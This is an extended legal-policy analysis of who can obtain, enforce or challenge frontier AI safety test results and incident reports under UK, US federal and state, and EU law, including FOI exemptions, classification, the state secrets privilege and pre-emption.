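The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, because the institute is part of a government department. If releasing a result would probably damage a developer's commercial interests, section 43 may allow officials to withhold it, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act does not require officials to weigh the public interest.

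A requester could argue, for example, that people using a model should know that the institute found it easy to misuse. The same test could favour secrecy if the result described a security hole the developer had not yet fixed.

Developers would probably also rely on section 41, which protects information that someone outside government has supplied in confidence. The act's usual public-interest test does not apply to that exemption, but the law of confidence has its own public-interest defence. Information from or about the intelligence agencies gets much stronger protection. Someone whose request fails can complain to the information regulator for free and then appeal to a tribunal, which is much cheaper than suing an American agency.

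### The state exemptions

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and employees' reports from the Public Records Act, so the public cannot obtain them through a records request. Officials can withhold a report without showing that releasing it would do harm, and the exemption appears to cover harmless passages too.

California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify such limits on public access. To justify this one, the Legislature found that these reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of an unrepaired security flaw, but a weak reason to withhold an old report about a problem the developer has since fixed.

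In a commentary for the *American University Business Law Review*, Martinez infers that developers may redact the documents they publish but not those they send only to the state. If so, California's confidential files may contain details that a developer would black out in a public report.

New York's exemption cites the wrong section number for internal-use reports, as described earlier. If a court read it literally, the state's general Freedom of Information Law would govern access to them. That law protects trade secrets, but it still protects other business information only if disclosure would cause substantial injury to a company's competitive position. A developer would find this harder to prove than confidentiality under *Argus Leader*. Illinois's general law similarly requires a claim of competitive harm for business information, so it would matter for any filing that the state's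 AI act does not keep secret.

SB 53 also lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government, where California's exemption does not apply. A state law does not count under Exemption 3, so a federal agency would need another reason to withhold its copy, probably Exemption 4. Requesters could therefore try asking a federal agency for a report that California must withhold, though they would first have to find out which agency had it.

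More reports could go to the federal government if Congress or an agency creates an equivalent incident-reporting rule. California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers comply with that rule instead of the state's, even if the federal rule requires no report to California. FOIA would then govern public access to those reports.

### Asking for dates instead of reports

A requester may learn more by asking for records about the reports, such as a log of when they arrived or letters about late ones, than by asking for the reports themselves. SB 53's exemption covers the reports but does not mention these other records.

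| Record to request | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Dates on which internal-use summaries arrived | A developer missed a quarter |
| A developer's letter setting another schedule | Whether the gap was allowed |
| Numbers of incident reports received and reviewed | The office neglected its duty to review them |
| Emails about late or incomplete filings | Officials knew about a problem |
| A reply that the office has no matching records | A developer may have filed nothing |

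The dates of reports can be enough to reveal a breach. In September 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of its reports described crashes that had happened several months or more earlier, according to the agency's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). A similar check would work for California's quarterly summaries. It would work less well for incident reports, because the 15-day deadline runs from the date the developer discovered the incident, which a log of when reports arrived would not show.

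The Office of Emergency Services could still resist a request. California's Public Records Act separately exempts records of investigations by the office and by the attorney general. It also exempts any record when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The office would have difficulty withholding a bare count or a list of dates on either ground, unless it revealed a current investigation. Requesters can sue and, if they win, recover legal fees.

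Agencies have to provide existing records but generally do not have to answer questions or write new explanations. A requester should therefore ask for the log, or for the emails acknowledging each filing, rather than just ask whether a company has complied.

A reply that no summary exists would not prove a breach, because the developer may not have made an assessment. But if the developer's published framework promised an assessment every quarter, the reply would give the attorney general a good reason to investigate. If the office's log showed fewer reviews than incident reports, a resident could seek a writ of mandate without a source inside the office.

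## What if the government classifies the testing?

Court cases and records requests get much harder when a test result is classified, meaning officials have formally restricted it because releasing it could damage national security. Since June 2026, the US government has been moving its testing of AI models toward classification.

### What is known about the testing

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before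 other trusted partners get them. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require them to publish anything or report to Congress.

The agencies met their deadline. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework for companies is unclassified but unpublished. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) relies on that distinction and leaves the classified benchmarks out of its request. Yet in October the government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified records. The framework may contain some classified passages, or officials may have classified it after the request arrived, which the rules allow under strict conditions.

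The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISI, made agreements with developers in May 2026 that support testing in classified environments. NIST says developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their older agreements. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

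The centre published some of its work, including evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June, administration officials told it to stop publishing assessments while they carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report. Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible. The centre had still not resumed publishing by November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent director and an annual budget of $10 million.

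CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither companies nor the government must release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The public therefore depends on what companies choose to say. Sam Altman, for example, has said that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review.

Britain's AI Security Institute could also report on the same models, but perhaps later than before. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them.

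### A company's secret and a government secret

A developer cannot classify its own test results. Under Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, officials may classify only information that is owned by, produced by or for, or controlled by the government. If OpenAI tests a model for its own purposes, the result may be a trade secret, but it doesn't become classified if the NSA later runs a similar test.

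Under California's SB 53, a developer would still have to summarise its own assessments of a model even if a federal assessment of the same model were classified. It could probably leave out what federal testers told it in confidence, since SB 53 allows redactions for national security and to comply with federal law. Outsiders would then struggle to tell whether a redaction hid a government secret or an embarrassing result from the company's own tests.

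### Two rules about state secrets

Under the older rule, courts dismiss a lawsuit at the start. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the estate of William Lloyd sought payment for spying behind Confederate lines under a secret contract with President Lincoln. The Supreme Court dismissed the claim because a trial would inevitably expose matters that both sides had agreed to keep secret. It applied the same rule in *Tenet v. Doe* (2005) to two people who said they had spied for the CIA during the Cold War.

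The other rule removes evidence but doesn't necessarily end the case. *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) arose from the crash of a B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians on board sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report without showing it even to a judge. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment. A federal appeals court still refused to reopen the case in 2005.

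A judge handles a claim under *Reynolds* in roughly this order:

1. The head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim. The privilege belongs to the government, so a private company can neither claim nor waive it.
2. The judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should examine the claim, sometimes by reading a classified explanation in private.
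3. If the claim succeeds, the evidence is out of the case, however badly the other side needs it.
4. The case continues without the evidence, unless the plaintiff can no longer prove their claim, the defendant loses a valid defence, or any trial would risk exposing the secret.

OpenAI therefore couldn't claim the privilege itself to resist California's demand for its incident records. The federal government would have to intervene and claim it.

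*Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981) is probably the closest precedent for a disclosure duty that nobody can enforce. Residents wanted the Navy to publish a study of the environmental effects of storing nuclear weapons at a base in Hawaii. The law required such a study if the Navy planned to store the weapons there, but the Navy would not say whether it did. The Supreme Court held that the Navy might have to prepare a study for its own use, but that a court could not examine whether it had obeyed the law. A court could well reach the same result if Congress required federal agencies to report on dangerous AI models and the existence of a particular test were classified.

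### The two decisions of 2022

In *FBI v. Fazaga*, three Muslim men from California accused the FBI of sending an informant to spy on them because of their religion. A surveillance law lets judges privately review certain secret evidence, and a lower court had held that this procedure replaced the state-secrets privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, noting that the law did not mention the privilege. The Court did not decide whether the government's claim of privilege was valid or whether the case should end.

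*United States v. Zubaydah* concerned a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay who wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. Journalists and a European court had already described the prison. The Supreme Court still upheld the state secrets privilege, because the contractors' testimony would amount to official confirmation, which could damage the CIA's relations with foreign intelligence services.

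Both decisions left the *Reynolds* procedure in place and strengthened the government's position. No court has ruled on a classified AI test, but a statute that merely lets judges read AI test results in private probably wouldn't displace the privilege. Congress would likely have to override it expressly, and the government might argue that even an express override was unconstitutional. A leaked result wouldn't necessarily help a plaintiff, since a court could still refuse to make the NSA or its contractors confirm it.

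### Secrecy can defeat standing first

Often the government doesn't need the privilege. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They regularly spoke to people the government was likely to watch but couldn't prove it had intercepted anything.

The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the plaintiffs lacked standing because their injury was not "certainly impending". The Court considered it speculative that officials would target the plaintiffs' contacts, use this law to do so, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting conversations, and capture ones that included the plaintiffs. Some plaintiffs had flown abroad to talk in person, but the Court held that people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm. It also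 rejected the idea that the government could privately tell the judge whom it was watching, since a terrorist could then sue to find out whether he was being watched.

Four months later, Edward Snowden leaked an order requiring the telephone company Verizon to hand over its call records, which proved that a related programme existed. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the American Civil Liberties Union, as a Verizon customer, had standing. But proof of surveillance is not always enough. In another case, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, survived an early challenge to its standing in 2017 but lost four years later because of the state-secrets privilege.

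Suppose a classified test shows that an AI model can disable hospital computers, and nobody warns the hospitals. A patient who fears an attack would have to show that the test took place, what it found, that criminals were about to attack her hospital, and that a warning would have stopped them. She would almost certainly fail under *Clapper*.

A patient injured in an attack would have a much better case for standing, but she would still need a legal claim. Executive Order 14409 wouldn't give her one, because it states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. She could sue the developer for negligence and rely on its own test records. If she demanded the classified result, the federal government could intervene, as it did in *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010). Five men had sued a Boeing subsidiary for allegedly helping the CIA fly them to places where interrogators tortured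 them. An appeals court dismissed the case six to five, partly because the company couldn't defend itself without risking the exposure of secrets.

By the same reasoning, a judge might dismiss the patient's case even if she could make it entirely from public evidence. This could happen if the classified test had found the model safe and the developer needed that result for its defence.

A developer is more likely to have standing to sue than a member of the public, because it knows when the government has acted against it. Protect Democracy alleges that a Commerce Department directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide within 90 minutes. Anthropic could have shown an injury without knowing what was in any secret assessment. But a developer has little reason to sue to have a test published when the test makes its product look dangerous.

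### Refusing to confirm or deny

In the 1970s, the CIA used a ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi requested records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the CIA said it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit accepted that an agency could give this answer, now called a Glomar response, but required it to justify the answer publicly in as much detail as possible.

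An agency may refuse to confirm or deny that records exist when their existence is itself exempt from disclosure, often under Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers classified records. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but judges usually defer to a detailed and plausible explanation of the danger of disclosure.

The NSA could probably refuse to confirm or deny that it had tested a particular unreleased model (a Glomar response), because the answer might reveal what it could measure or which companies cooperated. Altman's statement about Astra probably wouldn't prevent this, because courts generally require an official disclosure. The government would have more trouble refusing to confirm that its testing programme exists. In 2013, the D.C. Circuit rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had any records on drone strikes,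 after senior officials had publicly discussed the agency's interest in the strikes. The executive order and the centre's announcement of more than 40 evaluations are similar official acknowledgements.

### Oversight behind closed doors

Congress can examine classified information that the courts will not review. Members of the House and Senate intelligence committees can receive classified briefings, and federal law requires the president to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. It is less clear whether testing a company's model counts as an intelligence activity. Congress could avoid that dispute by requiring the NSA to send the committees every assessment that found a serious danger.

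The committees usually can't tell the public what they learn. The Senate has a procedure for releasing classified information over the president's objection but has never used it for that purpose. A senator could also reveal a test result in a speech in the chamber. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say there, though their colleagues could punish them.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can read internal records and interview staff. In 2008, Congress ordered five of them to review President George W. Bush's secret surveillance programme. They published an unclassified report the following year and put the sensitive details in a classified one. Congress often requires a public report with a classified annex for its committees. An AI law could require the public report to state how many models the agencies tested and whether the agencies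 met their deadlines, with the results for each model in the annex.

Inspectors general are not fully independent, however. Trump fired more than a dozen in January 2025, and a judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate those who had sued.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. But they do depend on the government, so they would be better at finding technical mistakes than at challenging the agencies' decisions about secrecy.

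### Publishing a total and keeping the details

Congress can make part of a secret public when courts have not, as the intelligence budget shows. William Richardson's lawsuit over the budget failed in 1974 because he lacked standing. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists later avoided that problem by using the Freedom of Information Act. The CIA disclosed the 1997 total, $26.6 billion, while his lawsuit was pending. But when he sued for the 1999 total, a judge accepted the agency's argument that a series of yearly totals could reveal trends and help foreign governments.

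Congress settled the matter in 2007 by requiring the director of national intelligence to publish, within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year, the total it appropriated for the National Intelligence Program. The first published total was $43.5 billion, and the total for 2024 was $76.5 billion. The government separately publishes the total for military intelligence, which was $29.8 billion in 2024. The amounts for individual agencies and projects generally remain secret. The president may also withhold the National Intelligence Program total by explaining to the intelligence committees why releasing it would damage national security.

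Congress could write a similar rule for classified AI testing. It might require a yearly report of how many models the agencies tested, how many serious dangers they found, and how much money and compute they used. No statute now requires this. The centre published its count of evaluations voluntarily and does not have to update it.

With so few developers, the government would need to design such totals carefully. Suppose it reported in June that it had tested four models and found one dangerous, then in July that the running totals were five and two. Anyone who knew which model it had tested in July would know the result. A yearly figure would hide individual results better, but it would arrive later.

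## Can developers or the federal government strike the duties down?

A developer can ask a court to strike down a disclosure duty on the grounds that it forces the company to speak or takes its trade secrets without payment. The federal government can also try to override a state's duty. None of these efforts had removed the reporting duties in California, New York or Illinois by December 2026, but a pending appeal over another California law could make those duties easier to challenge.

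### When a state may make a company speak

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech, asking whether the law serves a compelling interest and goes no further than that interest requires. Most laws fail this test.

Courts are more lenient when a law requires businesses to disclose facts about what they sell. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer's advertisement promised women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. It didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. It held that a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception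 and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Several lower courts have since applied this test to disclosures that serve other purposes, such as protecting health.

The Court limited the lenient test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy centres, even those that opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court ruled five to four that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. The lenient test did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. But the Court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

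*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI safety reporting, because it concerned a technology company's account of its own rules. A California law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they moderated content, including whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such posts. X sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these reports were not commercial speech because they required companies to take positions on politically contested categories. It applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement, partly because California could have asked for less, for instance whether a company moderated a category, without making it publish a definition. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

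The same court has since upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report on large price increases. It treated those reports as commercial speech, so *X Corp.* does not invalidate every law that requires companies to report to a state.

### Is a safety framework a label or an opinion?

A developer's safety documents contain both facts, such as a model's release date and whether an outside evaluator tested it, and opinions, such as how much help with a biological weapon is too much. A company that thinks warnings of AI catastrophe are exaggerated could object that SB 53 makes it discuss its product in terms it rejects, much as X objected to reporting on "hate speech".

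California's stronger argument is that SB 53 reports cover a different subject from X's. X had to explain which opinions it allowed people to publish, whereas SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it stops its product from killing people. That is much closer to the safety warnings that the Supreme Court left alone in *NIFLA*. California could also argue that SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds, but that isn't enough on its own, since X could also write its own definitions. A court would probably uphold the duty to publish the factual parts of a transparency report and might well uphold the framework requirement too, though the thresholds are most open to attack.

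The internal-use risk summary is harder to defend as commercial speech because it may concern models that the developer has never offered to customers. California could call it ordinary reporting to a regulator, like a factory's accident records. Its confidentiality may help California's defense, since the state published the reports in X's case.

### When publishing a trade secret is a taking

The Fifth Amendment bars federal and state governments from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. A trade secret can count as property, and publication destroys it.

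In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a chemical company, objected to the Environmental Protection Agency's use and release of data the company had submitted in order to sell pesticides. The Supreme Court asked what the law had led Monsanto to expect when it submitted each set of data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said about secrecy | Could releasing a trade secret be a taking? |
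|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | It made no promise | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The agency had to keep trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| From October 1978 | The agency could release health and safety data | No |

In the last period, Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell its products. Even for the middle period, the Court would not block the release, because Monsanto could sue for compensation instead.

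However, giving notice does not always protect a government. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the additives in each brand and let officials publish the lists if that might benefit public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, held that publishing the lists would be an unconstitutional taking. Judge Juan Torruella reasoned that the right to sell a lawful product was not a special benefit the state could offer in exchange for a company's secrets. He also doubted that publishing whole recipes would do enough for public health.

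The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about a program that made farmers give up part of their raisin crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* because "raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". California could argue that a model able to help kill dozens of people is more like a pesticide. But Massachusetts lost its case over cigarettes even though they are dangerous too.

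### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

xAI, the Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, is now using both arguments against another California law. AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), the Volokh Conspiracy law blog's extract from the first ruling in the case, lists the 12 topics the summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

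xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta in late 2025. It argued that its datasets are valuable "precisely because they are not public", as Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, reports. It also claimed that the law compels speech and is too vague. In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

Bernal accepted that training datasets could qualify as trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026). The company had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which made it harder for xAI to argue that nobody could comply without revealing trade secrets. xAI's argument about timing is stronger, because AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before California passed it. Developers therefore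 built some of those models without notice that they would have to disclose anything.

Bernal held that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between models. For example, a customer might want to know whether a developer had trained its model on certain medical data. But he doubted that *Zauderer* applied outside misleading advertising, and he used the stricter test from *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980), which requires a law to directly advance a substantial public interest without being more extensive than necessary. He thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning under that test but had not yet shown that it was likely to win. He also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage, because the law lists what a summary must include.

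xAI appealed. California told the Ninth Circuit that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that xAI asked the court on 18 November to reverse Bernal's ruling, and that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even a clear win for California would leave the final outcome open.

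The court's reasoning could matter more for SB 53 than the result. xAI argues that *Zauderer* covers only disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising or, failing that, only speech that proposes a sale. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), warns that this argument would call SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into question, along with common disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental law. That breadth is a reason to doubt that judges will accept the argument. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) defends AB 2013 as the equivalent of an ingredient label. The comparison works better for a list of data sources than for a safety framework, which also contains predictions and plans.

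### Safer in court, harder to enforce

SB 53 protects trade secrets much more than AB 2013 does. Sokhansanj calls the act's redactions and limits on public release a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of a takings claim. A developer can hardly argue that SB 53 forces it to publish a secret that the act lets it redact. The timing also helps California, because a developer has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and by then it knows the rules.

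If SB 53 required developers to publish full test results, a developer could sue, claiming that the results revealed how it builds its models. California removed much of the basis for that lawsuit by requiring only a summary and allowing redactions. This also makes the disclosure duty harder for outsiders to enforce, because they don't have the evidence they would need to challenge the summary.

Secrecy may also be hard to reverse. California has promised not to release incident reports and internal-use summaries in response to public-records requests. If legislators later decided to publish the reports already on file, a developer could argue that it is in the same position as Monsanto in the 1970s and demand compensation for any trade secrets in them. The state would face less legal risk if it changed the rule only for future reports.

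Legislators could require more disclosure without much of this legal risk by making developers publish the date of each risk assessment, the name of any outside evaluator, and whether the model crossed one of the developer's own thresholds. These are short factual statements with little value to a competitor. They would also have let The Midas Project, the nonprofit that accused OpenAI of failing to assign its risk tiers, check whether OpenAI had claimed to assign them.

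### The executive order of December 2025

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. President Trump has tried to remove state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

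An executive order directs federal officials and can't cancel a state law by itself. In January 2026, the Justice Department created a task force to challenge state AI regulations. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force depends on winning in court, whereas Congress overrode state law directly when it deregulated airlines. According to an internal memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force's main grounds are that state laws are unlawful, interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules.

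The commerce argument looks weak against SB 53. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers house pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 also treats developers the same wherever they are based. The argument about existing federal rules isn't much stronger, since no federal statute yet requires these safety reports.

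The Justice Department's main AI case so far was in Colorado, where xAI sued in April 2026 over a law meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in areas such as hiring and health care. Two weeks later the department asked to join the suit, arguing that the law itself required and authorised discrimination, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one. The discrimination argument would not work against SB 53, and the department does not appear to have sued over that act.

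In July, the FTC sought comments on a policy statement that laws like Colorado's are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC opposes the plan, arguing that the FTC has no power to override state law. A policy statement normally does not bind courts, so the FTC would still have to persuade a judge.

Political pressure has worked faster than litigation. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February, the White House told a Utah Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

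### What Congress might put in their place

Congress can override state AI laws, but so far it has refused to do so without setting its own rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Later proposals pair limits on state laws with a federal disclosure duty.

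Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, drafted an early version. His *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would require companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years to publish a safety framework. They could move sensitive details into a confidential annex.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) summarises. They then split the Act into several bills and in July introduced its catastrophic-risk provisions as the FRONTIER Act.

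| Proposal | What the public would see | Who would check or enforce it | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's draft | Safety framework, minus the confidential annex | The FTC; no mandatory outside audit | Three-year bar on new disclosure duties for developers |
| Great American AI Act draft | Safety framework; risks assessed and results before each release | Independent auditors every six months; Commerce Department oversight | Three-year freeze on laws about how developers build models |
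| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Safety framework, transparency reports and audit reports, with redactions; a register of developers | Yearly auditors; the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general | Bar on new state duties about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |

Ball's draft would let outsiders check the least, because developers could put the technical details in the annex. It would treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive business practice, and private citizens cannot sue over such practices under the FTC's main statute. But the FTC could seek a court order as well as penalties, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines.

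The FRONTIER Act would be much stronger than SB 53 in several ways. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026), so a report 90 days late could cost up to $90 million, compared with $1 million in California. The biggest developers would also have to give a licensed verifier access to their unredacted records at any time.

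The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would address two of SB 53's gaps. It would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if nobody was killed or injured, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. It would also let a new Commerce Department official set standards for how developers justify redactions.

State attorneys general who opted in would receive incident reports directly, which SB 53 does not guarantee to California's attorney general. Private citizens would gain less, since the summary mentions enforcement only by public officials. If reports went to a federal office instead of a state one, Californians would also have to sue in federal court when that office neglected its duties, where they could not use their state's generous standing rules.

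It is unclear whether the bill would override existing state laws. It forbids "new" obligations, so a court might decide that laws already in force still apply. But the summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. If the bill did override them, developers might have no duty to publish a framework for a time, because the federal framework would not be due until at least a year after the bill became law. California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive, since it relies on general consumer and nuisance laws, which the bill preserves.

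### The position in December 2026

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a committee hearing in November and perhaps a full House vote in December. By early December the House had not passed it, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Trahan is rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also require more incident reporting, and disclosures about AI systems that help build new models. Trahan has published an outline but not the full text.

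The industry and EPIC disagree about this approach, called a federal floor. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told a panel in December that companies need one consistent set of rules. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, said Congress should match the strongest state protections.

A federal floor could cause lawsuits, because a state law may be stricter than the floor in one respect and looser in another. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident but requires quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. If a federal law set a 72-hour deadline and required no quarterly summary, a court might have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or rule by rule.

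Any new bill will also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the 290 and 67 votes needed for an override if every member votes.

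## Who can enforce the European Union's reporting duties?

Only the European Commission can enforce the EU's reporting duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Its AI Office can demand a developer's test results. The Commission can itself fine a developer that refuses, whereas California's attorney general has to ask a court to enforce a subpoena. Outsiders can complain to the Office but can't make it act.

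### What developers must hand over

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That is a tenth of the American states' threshold. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act as amended in July 2026, shows that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A model with a trillion active parameters would cross it after training on this much text:

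10^25 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^12 tokens

A large developer may therefore have to give notice long before training ends. The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model qualifies, so the Commission should receive some information about compute that California never gets. The Commission still relies on the developer's own count, though it can designate a model that no one has reported to it.

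| What the developer produces | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of crossing 10^25 FLOP | The Commission | The model's name on a list, subject to trade secrets |
| Technical documentation | The AI Office, if it asks | Nothing |
| Summary of training content | The public | The summary, on the Office's template |
| Reports of serious incidents | The AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Nothing |
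| Safety framework and model reports, under the Code of Practice | The AI Office | Summaries, in some cases |

The technical documentation includes training compute, training time, test results and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers must keep it up to date, but the Office gets a copy only if it requests one. The Commission may set rules for measuring compute and energy so that the figures can be compared and verified.

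The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the act, but developers that don't sign it must show compliance by other adequate means. Signatories send the Office their safety framework and, normally before releasing a model, a report on its risks and safeguards. The framework must also identify who in the company is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. Signatories must publish summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as" that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

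The act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as a cybersecurity breach under the Code, even though it reportedly fell outside California's reporting rules.

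### The AI Office's powers

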